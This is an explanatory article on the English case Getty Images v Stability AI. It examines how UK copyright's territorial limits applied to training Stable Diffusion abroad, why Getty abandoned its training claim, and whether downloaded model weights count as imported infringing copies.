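# Territorial limits of UK copyright in Getty Images v Stability AI

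## The dispute and the law behind it

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English court case about whether United Kingdom copyright law applies to an artificial intelligence model whose developers trained it abroad on copied photographs. Getty Images, which licenses stock and news photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court rejected the only copyright claim Getty was still pursuing by the end of the trial, and found for Getty on a small part of its trade mark claim. Getty appealed on copyright, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026 but had not published a judgment by 6 December.

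UK copyright applies only within the UK, but a developer can rent computers in many other countries to train a model and then put it online for anyone in Britain to download. If UK law covers only copying that happens in the UK, training the model abroad might be enough to avoid it, unless another rule applies when the model enters the country. The central question in the case is therefore how far UK law applies to a model made elsewhere.

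### The parties and the model

Getty has been in business since 1995 and licenses photographs, film footage and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. Its websites display hundreds of millions of items, each with a caption and a watermark that Getty removes only when a customer takes a licence. The captions matter here because image generators are trained on pictures paired with descriptions. Getty launched its own generator in 2023 with the chip company NVIDIA and trained it on its licensed stock library.

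Getty owns some of this material and holds the rest under licence from photographers. It estimates that more than 50,000 of them license their work to it exclusively. Five of the six claimants are Getty companies, from New York, Ireland, Canada and England. The sixth is the American company of the photographer Thomas Barwick, who has about 35,000 still images on Getty's sites.

Stability is an English company, incorporated in November 2019, but Stable Diffusion is much harder to tie to one country. Academic researchers in Munich and Heidelberg developed the method and published it in December 2021. LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, compiled the dataset, a list of 5.85 billion image web addresses with the text that accompanied each image. Stability supplied the computing power by giving two of the researchers access to a cluster of Amazon's machines outside the UK. The first public versions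 came out in August 2022, and that November Stability released version 2.0, which its developers had trained from scratch. Stability admitted that one large English-language portion of the LAION list contains about 12.3 million Getty items, but did not accept that all of them were used in training.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise. Before training, its weights (the numbers that determine what the network does) are random. The training software compresses an image into a smaller numerical form and adds a random amount of noise, like the static on an old television. The network predicts the noise, using the image's caption as a clue. The software measures the error in the prediction and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this batch by batch until it has gone through the whole dataset, sometimes more than once. A single image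 normally moves the weights very little, and the weights change most consistently where many images share a pattern. To use the finished model, a person types a description, called a prompt. The network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until it has produced a picture. This stage, called inference, requires no training images.

Training requires copies of the images, which raises the copyright issue. The LAION list contains web addresses and captions, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures. By Stability's account, the process stored a copy of each image in Amazon's cloud and then made temporary copies in the memory of the processors that did the training. Both sides accepted that training involved this kind of copying, but they disagreed about where it had happened and what it meant for the resulting model weights.

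People in Britain could use the trained model in two ways. They could download the weights and run the model on their own computers, or send prompts to a hosted service such as Stability's DreamStudio, which kept the model on servers outside the UK and sent users only the images.

### Copying in Britain and importing copies into Britain

The main UK copyright statute is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA). Section 16 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right "in the United Kingdom" to copy the work, issue copies to the public, rent or lend it, perform or show it in public, communicate it to the public (which includes putting it online) and adapt it. Anyone else who does any of these things with the whole work or a substantial part of it without a licence, or authorises someone else to do so, infringes the copyright.

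The difficulty comes from the words "in the United Kingdom". Under the principle of territoriality, a country's copyright covers only acts that its law places within its borders, whatever the nationality of the person doing them. If an English company copies a photograph onto a computer in Virginia, section 16 gives the owner no claim over that copy, though the owner may well have one under American law. Section 16 does cover an American company that copies the same photograph in Leeds. Stability's registration in England therefore did not by itself bring the training of Stable Diffusion under the CDPA.

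UK law defines copying broadly. Under section 17 of the Act, it means reproducing a work in any material form, expressly including electronic storage. It also covers copies that are temporary or incidental to some other use of the work. On that wording, the stored downloads and the short-lived copies in processor memory would both be copying if the training had run in a UK data centre. Whether they would also infringe copyright would depend on the exceptions elsewhere in the Act.

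Doing or authorising one of the section 16 acts is primary infringement, and a copier can be liable under that section without knowing that the work was protected. The Act deals separately with people who import or deal in infringing copies, under the heading *Secondary infringement of copyright*. Section 22 covers a person who imports an "article" that is an infringing copy, unless the import is for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers a person who possesses such an article in the course of a business, sells it, hires it out, offers it for sale or hire, or exhibits or distributes it commercially. It also covers distribution outside business if there is enough of it to harm the copyright owner. A person is liable under either section only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy.

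Under section 27 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, an article is an "infringing copy" if making it infringed copyright. Getty's case came to depend on section 27(3), which extends this definition to imports. An article that someone has imported into the UK, or proposes to import, is also an infringing copy if making it *in the United Kingdom* would have infringed copyright.

The law is easy to apply when a factory abroad presses discs of a British band's album without permission and a wholesaler ships them to the UK port of Felixstowe.

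- The pressing took place outside the UK, so the factory has not infringed UK copyright by copying.
- The same pressing in Britain would have been an infringement, so under section 27(3) the discs are infringing copies. This holds even if the pressing was perfectly legal where it happened, because the test looks only to UK law.
- The wholesaler infringes under section 22 if they knew or had reason to believe what the discs were, and a shop that sells them with the same knowledge infringes under section 23.
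- A tourist who brings one disc home in a suitcase to listen to falls within the private-use exception to section 22.

(Putting the discs on the British market for the first time is also a primary infringement, under section 18, so the wholesaler may be liable twice over. And section 27(3) leaves out goods that the copyright owner had already put on the market, or agreed to have put on the market, in the European Economic Area.)

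The rule is meant to stop people from avoiding UK copyright by making copies abroad and importing them. Getty argued that Stability had done much the same with model weights in place of discs. Unlike discs, the weights are downloaded rather than shipped as physical objects, and Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stores no copies of its photographs. The High Court held that the rule could apply to a download, but that Getty's claim failed because the model stored no copies.

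### From claim to appeal

The litigation has run for nearly four years, and the case that reached the Court of Appeal is much smaller than the one Getty started.

- 16 January 2023: Getty issued its claim. A letter to Stability of the same date alleged the scraping of some 12 million links to Getty content.
- 1 December 2023: Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused to end two of the claims without a trial. Stability had argued that all the training took place in the United States, as the law firm Gowling WLG reported, so that a claim over it under UK copyright was bound to fail.
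- 9 to 30 June 2025: The same judge heard the trial over twelve days, with 19 witnesses. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty gave up three of its claims.
- 4 November 2025: She gave judgment.
- 16 December 2025: In a further ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks.
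- Week of 9 November 2026: The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal, which the law firm Pinsent Masons previewed in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Getty had begun with six claims, including infringement of database right and passing off. Database right is separate from copyright and protects the investment in assembling a database. Passing off means misleading customers into thinking that one trader's goods or services come from another.

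| Claim | What Getty alleged | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability copied millions of Getty's images in the UK to train and develop Stable Diffusion | Getty abandoned it, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK |
| Outputs | Images that Stable Diffusion generated reproduced Getty's photographs | Getty abandoned it after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the examples |
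| Database right | Stability infringed Getty's rights in its database of images and captions | Getty abandoned it, because it depended on the training and outputs claims |
| Secondary infringement | Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy, which Stability imported and distributed | The judge dismissed it; Getty's appeal concerns this claim |
| Trade marks | Stable Diffusion generated images carrying Getty and iStock watermarks | Getty won in part, on a few example watermarks from early versions |
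| Passing off | The same watermarks misled the public | The judge declined to decide it, since it seemed to add nothing to the trade mark findings |

Getty's trade mark win was small. The High Court described its findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope", and the judge could not say how often such watermarks had appeared in ordinary use. The secondary infringement claim matters far more to the industry. When she gave permission to appeal, the judge said the claim raised a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ, and which no court had considered before in relation to an AI model. She thought the answer might affect software more generally.

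The judge also formally dismissed the claims that Getty had abandoned, because Getty had fought them through weeks of evidence and at vast expense. At her insistence, the order, which the court sealed on 5 January 2026, records that Getty fought the claims to closing submissions and then abandoned them, as the law firm CMS reported. (That date may be why some accounts place the ruling in early 2026.) The High Court explained in December that she wanted to prevent anyone from suggesting later, in the UK or elsewhere, that the court had ruled on those claims. The case therefore leaves open whether training Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in Britain.

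## Why Getty dropped its claim over training

The training claim was the most direct claim available under section 16, and it depended on where the copying had happened. Stability admitted that at least some of the training images came from Getty's websites but denied that any of the copying had taken place in Britain. After more than two years of litigation, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of copying there.

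### Where each step took place

The first step was compiling the list of links, which was done by LAION, the Hamburg non-profit. It announced a list of about 400 million image addresses in August 2021 and the much larger LAION-5B in March 2022. It made both by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with captions. According to Smith's 2025 judgment, Stability admitted giving LAION hosting on its Amazon cluster, outside the UK, around the time LAION-5B came out. The list contains no pictures, so keeping it on a computer in London would not have put copies of Getty's photographs there.

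The German researchers, a group known as CompVis, designed the model. They had already trained their own model on the smaller list, and both sides agreed that Stability was not responsible for that one. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of the company Runway then developed the first Stable Diffusion on Stability's cluster. Rombach joined Stability in autumn 2022, after the first release, and stayed in Germany.

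The next steps were downloading the pictures, which engineers call materialisation, and then copying them temporarily in the processors' memory. A copyright claim over training would mainly concern these copies, and Stability said that all of them were made on the Amazon cluster, outside the UK. Thomas Brox, the computer scientist who gave expert evidence for Stability, estimated that the downloaded LAION-5B dataset was around 220 terabytes, so an office in London could hardly have done the same work on its own machines.

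Getty did not have to prove that the main training run took place in Britain, because each photograph has its own copyright and a developer who copies even one onto a laptop in London has copied it in the UK. Hany Farid, Getty's expert and a professor at Berkeley, explained that developers typically keep a training dataset on a desktop or laptop during the initial work on a model. Most of the argument over location was about whether anyone had done this earlier, smaller-scale work in Britain.

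### The 2023 ruling

Stability tried to end the training claim in July 2023, before filing a defence, by asking for summary judgment. A court can give summary judgment against a claimant who has no realistic prospect of success. At this stage, the judge must not hold a "mini-trial" on the papers and must allow for evidence that may come out later, especially through disclosure, when each side hands over its relevant documents.

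Getty had little to go on at this point. Smith (2023), in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, noted that only one paragraph of its claim connected the training to the UK. In that paragraph Getty said that many of Stability's development team lived and worked in the UK, including its lead generative AI developer, and asked the court to infer that they had downloaded Getty's images there. (Stability's launch announcement in August 2022 gave that job title to Katherine Crowson, who lived in the United States according to the company's evidence.)

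Stability's main witness was its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque. He said that in November 2021 the company had obtained its Amazon cluster in American data centres. Rombach first contacted him towards the end of May 2022, and Mostaque then gave Rombach and Esser access to the cluster. Both lived outside the UK, and their work on the cluster led to the August release. Mostaque lived in London but said he had never worked on developing or training the model.

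He was also "confident" that no employee based in the UK had ever done so. To check this, he had ruled some people out by their job titles and asked his human resources team to contact the others, or their managers if they had left. He did not tell the court what they replied. A second witness statement added six people in the UK, whom Stability's legal team had checked in the same way.

The finance chief, Peter O'Donoghue, supported him with Amazon billing records showing that all the processing Stability had bought for training was in American regions. O'Donoghue added that the London office, in Notting Hill, had ordinary laptops and none of the server racks that large-scale training needs.

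Getty answered with Mostaque's own public statements and with gaps in the company's records:

- In an interview posted in August 2022, Mostaque said that LAION's people had worked closely with Stability and that some of them were its employees. In answer to a question about bad outputs from the model, he talked about programmers from Russia and Ukraine and said that Stability had "fast tracked their residency in the UK". He spoke again that December of bringing Ukrainian developers to Britain. His witness statements did not mention LAION or explain who the programmers were.
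- Stability had told a court in California, in a separate lawsuit, that Mostaque was sharing AI-generated images from as early as May 2021. Mostaque said he had done this in a personal capacity.
- On Mostaque's dates, the work took about three months. Farid thought nine months or more was likely for software of this type. In an interview posted in January 2023, Mostaque had said that work on image and other models began about 14 months earlier, and had suggested that Rombach first contacted him in February 2022.
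- The billing records showed some data transfers between Amazon's London data centres and three in the United States. The charge was small, but Farid said the data could include a large number of images. O'Donoghue was confident that it had nothing to do with training, though he had "yet to determine exactly" what it was.
- A confidential plan suggested that Stability had used other computers before it moved its work to Amazon. Its barrister said these were in the United States too, but Stability had put in no evidence of that.

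Most of this evidence was ambiguous. Stability's barrister argued that the programmers might have been working on other products, and the judge accepted that some of the interviews might not have been about Stable Diffusion. In passages reproduced by the technology law blog TechnoLlama, she said that at a trial Stability's evidence would on its face give "strong support" to a finding that no training or development took place in the UK. But she could not rule out that a fuller investigation would lead to a different conclusion, so the claim had to go to trial.

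The ruling therefore depended on how thoroughly Stability had investigated its own history. Freshfields' *High Court refuses Stability AI’s application for summary judgment* likewise attributed the result partly to the company's incomplete inquiries into its UK staff and its failure to address Getty's new evidence. TechnoLlama criticised press releases that said the judge had disbelieved Stability, and suggested that the case might have ended there if the company had not made its public statements. That seems right for the training claim, although Getty's other claims would have survived. The judge expected the later evidence to cover the London transfers, the earlier computers, the Russian and Ukrainian programmers and the work of each member of the UK development team.

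### What happened at trial

When the trial opened in June 2025, Getty had already stopped claiming that the "Final Training", the last stage of the process, took place in the UK, which left only the earlier stages. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a report on the opening by the intellectual property blog The IPKat, Getty wanted the court to draw an inference from the absence of evidence from key people. Stability replied that it had spent nearly £3 million on disclosure and had done everything required of it.

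Several of the people who knew most about the early work did not give evidence. Stability did not call Mostaque or its chief technical officer, Tom Mason. It also withdrew Richard Vencu as a witness the day before he was due to appear. Vencu had worked on its training infrastructure from February 2022. Stability's lawyers later explained that his evidence was only about computing resources, that Getty had dropped the claim over final training, and that he might be asked about illegal images in LAION's data and would need his own legal advice on those questions.

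The witnesses who did appear could not fill all the gaps in the evidence. Cedric Wagrez, the head of data strategy, had joined in October 2023 and knew little about the datasets used for the earlier models. An IT specialist accepted in cross-examination that his search for Stability's laptops in the UK was flawed. Smith also found that Mikhail Konstantinov, a research scientist, had not been a candid witness.

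Gaps like these would not have won the case for Getty. When a party fails to call an obvious witness, an English court can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party, but the claimant has to give it a reason to do so. The judge refused to draw one from the absence of Mostaque and Mason because Getty had not tried to establish whether they were available or said in any detail what they could have added. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought this kind of argument had always been unlikely to work, since the judge had shown in an earlier ruling that she considered the inferences Getty wanted speculative.

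On 20 June, the eighth day of the trial, Getty wrote that its decision to abandon the claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence", as Smith recorded that December. It withdrew them on the first day of closing submissions, according to A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world*. Getty called this a "pragmatic decision". Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a news report from that week, quotes Getty's explanation that no Stability witness could describe the training process "from start to finish" and that there was "only evidence that these acts occurred outside the jurisdiction".

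Getty gave two reasons for dropping the claim. The first was that no witness knew the whole process, so some copying in Britain might have gone unrecorded. The second was that all the evidence placed the copying abroad, so there may have been none in Britain to find. The second explanation is more likely for the main training run, given the billing records and the size of the dataset. It is harder to be sure about the early development work because the people who knew most about it did not testify.

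Alex Shandro, a lawyer who watched the trial for A&O Shearman, had expected the difficulty. "We know that most of the training happened in the U.S.," he told the Associated Press, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Getty Images Drops Main Copyright Claims Against Stability AI* (2025). Newsday reported that he also thought Getty might be choosing to focus on its American lawsuit.

Even if CompVis researchers had done some of the copying for version 1 of the model in Britain, Getty would still have had to show that Stability was legally responsible for it. The judge found that Stability had been involved in developing that version alongside CompVis, but that the evidence showed no more than assistance. Under English law, a company does not directly infringe copyright by paying for someone else's computing, or even by commissioning or procuring the work. It can be jointly liable for another person's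 infringement, but Getty had expressly disclaimed that argument in an order of March 2025.

### The database right claim and the missing finding

Getty dropped its database right claim as well as the other two. It had alleged that Stability extracted a substantial part of its collection of images and captions. Database right is territorial, like copyright, as the law firm Reed Smith points out, so extraction to servers in the United States does not infringe the UK right. Getty also relied on the reuse of its material in images generated for UK users, but it had only 16 examples by The IPKat's count, and it had just dropped its copyright claim over outputs.

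The database right claim had other weaknesses that the court never had to examine. The Getty company that claimed the right was Irish, and Stability argued that it had not made the necessary investment and had in any case transferred its rights to its American parent. The alleged transfer mattered because American companies cannot hold this right. Getty disputed both points but accepted that it had no database right in anything added after Brexit.

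Because Getty withdrew the training claim, the court never decided where the training took place. Smith noted that Stability had always said it was outside the UK but had not asked for a formal declaration, so she wrote, "I need make no finding on the point". Elsewhere she wrote that it was "now accepted" that training had not taken place in the UK, and referred to training in "the United States, or elsewhere". These remarks reflect what Getty had conceded and are easy to misread as findings. At its narrowest, the concession was only that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

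In the December 2025 ruling, Smith dismissed the abandoned claims instead of treating them as discontinued. The order records that Getty gave them up, so a developer cannot cite the dismissal as a ruling that training on Getty's photographs was lawful.

### What would have counted as copying in Britain

Getty had pleaded that Stability downloaded its images onto servers or computers in the UK. Section 17 defines copying broadly, so a lot of ordinary development work would have counted as copying.

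| Act in Britain | Does it copy the photographs in the UK? | Exception a developer might rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the LAION list | No, it contains only links and captions | None needed for the photographs |
| Scraping pictures to a UK server, or storing a dataset there | Yes, by electronic storage | Section 29A |
| Training on UK processors with pictures stored abroad | Yes, by temporary copies in memory | Section 28A or 29A |
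| Fine-tuning a finished model on the photographs | Yes, usually by both stored and temporary copies | Section 28A for the temporary copies, or 29A |
| Testing a model against sample photographs on a laptop | Yes, if the photographs reach the laptop | Section 28A or 29A |
| Designing the network or writing its code | No | None needed |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It needs far less computing power than training from scratch, so it is much easier to do in Britain. People who download Stable Diffusion can fine-tune it on their own data. A British company that did so with unlicensed Getty photographs would be copying them in the UK, wherever Stability had trained the original model.

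Remote working is a less obvious case. If an engineer in London uses a cluster in Virginia to download a million photographs and never opens one on the laptop, all the stored copies are in Virginia, so section 16 does not cover them. Authorising someone else to do the copying does not seem to change this, because section 16 only forbids authorising acts that would themselves need permission under UK law. The 2025 judgment did not have to consider the point. In practice, though, remote engineers rarely keep every copy abroad, and UK copyright would apply as soon as the engineer downloaded a sample to the laptop to check it.

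Copying in Britain is still lawful if one of the Act's exceptions covers it. Section 28A allows temporary copies of photographs and most other works if the copy is transient or incidental, is an integral and essential part of a technological process, and has no independent economic significance. The copy's sole purpose must also be to let an intermediary transmit the work over a network or to enable a lawful use of it.

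A developer could argue that the copies in processor memory meet these conditions, since they last only briefly and training cannot run without them. The harder question is whether training on unlicensed photographs is a "lawful use". The developer would say that copyright lets owners control the copying of a picture but not its analysis. Getty could reply that the copying has a commercial purpose, and that section 28A was meant for things like web browsing, not for building a rival source of images. Even if the developer won that argument, the exception would probably not cover the download, because a dataset stored so that the software can read it repeatedly is hard to describe as transient.

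Section 29A, the exception for text and data mining, allows stored copies. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The copy must come with an acknowledgement of the source unless that is impossible in practice. A contract cannot override this permission, so Getty's website terms could not have removed it. But the researcher infringes copyright by later using the copy for another purpose or passing it to someone else without the owner's permission.

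That test would be hard to apply to version 1 of Stable Diffusion. University researchers led the work, and CompVis called the weights "research artifacts". But a company supplied the computing power, the licence allowed commercial use, and on the day of the public release Stability recommended its own commercial service, DreamStudio, to people who wanted to use the model. If the training had taken place in London, a court would have had to decide whether the copying was for a non-commercial purpose at the time, and whether the company's plans for the model affected the answer. Later versions would be easier to assess. Stability released version 2.0 itself, as a business, so section 29A would be unlikely to cover the copies used to train it.

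There is a reasonable case that commercial training in Britain on unlicensed photographs infringes copyright, at least by storing copies, but the High Court did not rule on it. Iain Connor, a lawyer at Michelmores, said that the outcome "leaves the UK without a meaningful verdict" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Simon Barker of the law firm Freeths told Tobitt that the judgment would give developers some comfort, because training on large datasets would not in itself expose them to liability in the UK if the works were not stored or reproduced. That is true of training abroad, but the judgment offers little comfort to developers who train in Britain, because training an image model usually begins with storing the works.

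### Proving where a model was trained

A copyright owner has to prove that the copying happened in the UK, but the developer has nearly all the evidence of where it took place. Getty could find its photographs in the public LAION list and see its watermarks in some of the model's output, but neither showed where the training computers were. To find out, Getty needed Stability's cloud bills, server logs and staff records, which it could get only by suing and reaching disclosure.

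After the judgment, Tobitt reports, Getty said it was "deeply concerned" that even well-resourced companies faced significant challenges in protecting their work without transparency requirements. It had spent millions of pounds on a case against a single developer, and it asked governments, including the UK's, for stronger transparency rules. Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons had similarly said in June that if a company of Getty's size could not prove its case, smaller creators could hardly expect to.

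Most photographers could not have afforded to get as far as disclosure. But Getty's case is weaker evidence for transparency rules than the company suggested in its statement. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, no evidence of training or development in the UK emerged in disclosure or at trial. Better records might have revealed some early work in London, but they might equally have confirmed Stability's account and ended the claim sooner.

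A rule making developers publish a list of the works used in training would have helped Getty with a point that was hardly in dispute. Stability had admitted that at least some Getty images were used to train Stable Diffusion, and had agreed not to contest the point for 17 sample works. Getty nevertheless described it as a "key finding" that its works were used, wherever the training took place. Smith declined to find how many were used in total. To help with the training claim, a rule would also have had to make developers record where they stored and processed the works.

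Stability's general counsel, Christian Dowell, welcomed the ruling, saying that it "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue", according to a news report on LexisNexis. That was a fair description of Stability's own position in the UK until Getty obtained permission to appeal. It is much less accurate about the law on training, since Getty had withdrawn the claim that would have required the court to decide it.

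## When a model counts as imported into Britain

Without the training claim, Getty's copyright case rested on the rule for imports. The import claim failed because the judge decided that the model's weights were not an infringing copy. But she agreed with Getty on most of the other points it had to prove, including that something intangible could be an "article".

### Can software be an "article"?

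The Act does not define "article". In its 2023 application, Stability argued that the secondary infringement sections cover dealings in physical goods and not, for example, putting software on a website. The judge noted good policy reasons for including intangible things but left the question for trial, according to D Young & Co's *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges*.

At trial, Stability relied partly on how lawyers normally use the word "article". It said that none of the examples in *Stroud's Judicial Dictionary*, which collects the meanings of words in statutes and court decisions, included intangible matter or abstract information. It also argued that importing and possessing are things people do with physical objects. On importing, it cited *LA Gear v Hi-Tec Sports*, a case about shoes in which the judge said that importation happened when the goods were physically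 received in the country. On possession, it cited *Your Response v Datateam*, in which the Court of Appeal refused to let a data company keep a customer's database until the customer paid its bill. Stability took that case to mean that nobody can possess intangible information.

Stability's other argument, as CMS summarised it, was that electronic copies already existed in 1988, so Parliament could have mentioned them in the secondary infringement sections but did not. Stability contrasted these sections with the Act's provisions on unregistered designs, and asked the judge to read the debates in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

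Getty replied that a news article or an article of the constitution does not have to be a physical object. It also noted that sections 22 and 23 refer to "an article which is" an infringing copy, and argued that if a copy can be electronic, so can an article. It saw nothing in the words "importing", "selling" or "distributing" that limited them to physical goods.

The High Court preferred Getty's reading. The judge thought the dictionary examples didn't help much because "article" takes its meaning from its context. In these sections the context is infringing copies, so she asked whether an infringing copy could be intangible. Section 17 defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 such a medium would have been something like a floppy disk or magnetic tape, but she thought the words were broad enough to cover cloud storage. A copy in the cloud could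 therefore be an infringing copy, and so an article. She found support in a 2022 decision of the EU's Court of Justice, *Austro-Mechana v Strato*, which held that saving a work to cloud storage reproduces it.

The judge also relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means courts normally interpret it in the light of later changes, including new technology. They can apply old wording to new facts of the same kind, but they cannot fill gaps that Parliament left. She thought cloud storage was the same kind of storage Parliament had in mind. Cloud storage had not been invented in 1988, so Parliament could not have left it out on purpose.

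The principle does not always extend a statute to newer technology. The judge took her account of it from *News Corp v HMRC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat digital editions as "newspapers" for a zero rate of VAT. But that was a tax case, and courts had to interpret the zero rate narrowly. A broad reading is easier to justify in copyright law because it is meant to protect authors.

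The judge's statement that copies in the cloud have "no physical instantiation" is less convincing, because cloud files are stored on physical disks in data centres. Stability could reasonably say that the disk is the article and that the Act needs no updating. However, when someone downloads a file, the disk stays where it is and only the data crosses the border. The judge's better argument was that authors would lose protection if the Act did not cover electronic copies that people deal in electronically.

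She was not persuaded by Stability's other points:

- **The earlier cases.** The comment in *LA Gear* was about a shipment of shoes, and *Your Response* was about possession under the general law. Neither dealt with importing or possessing an infringing copy under the Act.
- **Section 56.** This section deals with someone who buys an electronic copy, lawfully makes further copies, and then passes on the original. Any copies the buyer keeps count as infringing copies. Getty said this showed that infringing copies could be electronic, while Stability said that Parliament would not have needed the rule if they already could be. The judge accepted that the section fills a gap, but not that electronic copies fall outside the ordinary rule.
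- **Hansard.** A court can consult parliamentary debates if a statute is ambiguous or obscure, or if its ordinary meaning would be absurd. The judge found no such problem. She also rejected Stability's suggestion that she read the debates first to see whether they contradicted Getty. In any case, the extracts seemed to be mainly about broadcasts and cable programmes, so she doubted that they were clear enough to help.

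Lawyers disagree about how surprising the result was. Squire Patton Boggs' *Getty Images US Inc and others v Stability AI Limited* calls it unsurprising because lawyers had "long" accepted that an article could be intangible. That seems too strong, since the judge called the issue novel. The nearest earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, concerned a physical memory chip.

Taylor Wessing (2025) thought the finding went against the Act's wording and structure, and doubted that authors needed it, because primary infringement already covers many electronic copies. If someone in Leeds downloads a pirated e-book, for example, they make a copy in the UK, and the website may be liable for communicating the book to the public. If a business keeps the file on a hard drive, the drive is a physical article anyway. This answers the judge's policy argument well, but does not address Getty's point about the words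 "an article which is" an infringing copy.

Under EU law, much of which still applies in the UK after Brexit, the right to control distribution applies to physical copies. The law firm Latham & Watkins said that the judgment did not address its apparent conflict with this position, and that a High Court judge arguably had no power to depart from it without a ruling from a higher court. However, sections 22 and 23 predate the EU directive that created the general distribution right, so it is not obvious that the directive limits them.

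### Downloads and hosted services

Suppose a user in Leeds downloads the weights of version 2.1, which Stability released in December 2022, from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The user now has a complete copy of the weights on a computer in the UK and can generate pictures offline. The High Court held that downloads like this are imports under the Act.

The judge did not have to decide whether Stability or the user was the importer, because under section 27(3) it does not matter who has imported the article or proposes to import it. Stability could therefore be liable under section 23 for distributing the article, even if each user had imported it.

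Section 22 exempts imports for private and domestic use, which would cover a user who only makes pictures for fun. A design studio that downloaded the model for its work would not be exempt, and it would also possess the file in the course of a business, which section 23 covers. If the weights were an infringing copy, British companies using them could therefore be liable as well as Stability, provided they had the necessary knowledge.

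Nobody counted the British downloads, but a Stability witness, Mr Auerhahn, agreed that there would have been many downloads of version 2 and the later XL models, and the judge thought the number might run into millions. There was no clear evidence of where Hugging Face kept its servers, and Getty told the court that it did not need a finding on this. If the file came from a server in Britain, the weights must have entered the country earlier to reach it. That might change who had imported them, but they would still have come from abroad.

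Suppose the same user opens DreamStudio and types "a lighthouse in a storm". The model runs on a server abroad, and only the finished picture comes back to Leeds. Getty accepted that no copy of the model enters Britain this way. The judge held that remote software services like DreamStudio could not amount to secondary infringement, however she interpreted the rest of the Act.

She reached the same conclusion about Stability's Developer Platform, which opened in July 2023 and lets other companies' apps send requests to models that Stability hosts abroad. A British company could therefore build an app around Stable Diffusion without importing the model, even if the model generated every picture the app's customers saw.

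In October 2022, when the model was new, TechCrunch quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, as saying that the hosted service DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had created over 170 million images. Stability put downloads of the open version at more than 200,000. These figures are worldwide, but they suggest that a rule covering only downloads would leave out a lot of the model's use.

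Popple and Acton (2026), writing for Taylor Wessing, pointed out that even if Stability lost the appeal, it could presumably get around the law by ending downloads and continuing to serve British customers through the version hosted abroad. A victory for Getty might therefore restrict open models, which people can download and modify, more than closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers.

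The judge's reasoning depends on where the servers are. If a provider moved a copy of the weights to a London data centre to give British users faster responses, it would be bringing the model into the UK and could no longer rely on the finding about DreamStudio. Taylor Wessing expected developers to store their weights abroad for this reason.

### Who was responsible for each version

Getty also had to connect Stability to the downloads. This was a problem for the first public versions, 1.1 to 1.4, because people downloaded them from pages belonging to CompVis, the German research group. Getty accepted that its secondary infringement claim over these versions would fail unless Stability was responsible for those pages.

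Some documents supported Getty's case. Stability admitted in its defence that it "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022. That June, Mostaque asked a potential backer to support "our cutting edge open image model", and in July he told colleagues that "we" would release the model on both CompVis's and Stability's pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The judge thought that partners working together would naturally talk like this. At the time of the release, Stability's GitHub page was not ready, and its announcements linked to the CompVis pages. The licence named Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser "and contributors" as the copyright owners. By contrast, when Stability released version 2.0 that November, it directed users to "our GitHub" and the licence named Stability.

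Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, suggested giving the academic model and Stability's service different names. He worried that if people used the open model to make "horrible things", it would be hard to explain that Stability's filtered service was separate. The judge inferred from this that he regarded the model as CompVis's product.

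The judge concluded that Stability had publicised the first versions but had not published them on the CompVis pages. Its links only directed people to the files. Getty asked her to draw an inference from Stability's withdrawal of Richard Vencu, an infrastructure specialist, as a witness. She accepted that he might have had useful evidence about the release, but the documents contradicted the inference Getty wanted.

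The judge considered only whether Stability had published the files itself, because Getty had disclaimed joint liability. Another claimant could argue joint liability on similar facts, so this result may not protect companies that fund academic models.

Stability accepted responsibility for the later versions:

| Version | How people could get it | Would using it bring a copy of the model into the UK? | Was Stability responsible for that release? |
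|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Download from CompVis pages | Yes | No |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Stability's hosted services | No | Yes |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Download or hosted service | Only by download | Yes |
| XL Beta | Hosted service | No | Yes |
| XL 0.9, XL Base 1.0 and XL Turbo | Download; some also through hosted services | Only by download | Yes |
| 1.6 | Hosted service | No | Yes |

(Version 1.5, an unofficial release from October 2022, was no longer part of Getty's case.)

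The High Court judgment is inconsistent about version 1.6. In one paragraph, the judge found that Stability had distributed it through Hugging Face, along with version 2 and the XL models. But earlier she wrote that Stability had never published the weights for version 1.6 and that people apparently could not download it. She also left it out of her list of downloadable versions. Including it among the distributed models looks like a mistake, and on her reasoning about hosted services, version 1.6 should fall outside the claim.

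The same paragraph contains a smaller error. The judge found that Stability had distributed the models in the course of business but cited section 23(d), which covers distribution outside business, instead of section 23(c). The error does not seem to affect the outcome, because Getty's case was about business distribution throughout.

### What Stability knew

Secondary infringement also requires knowledge. Stability's defence was that it did not know or believe that the model reproduced any of its training images. It called no witness specifically to address its knowledge.

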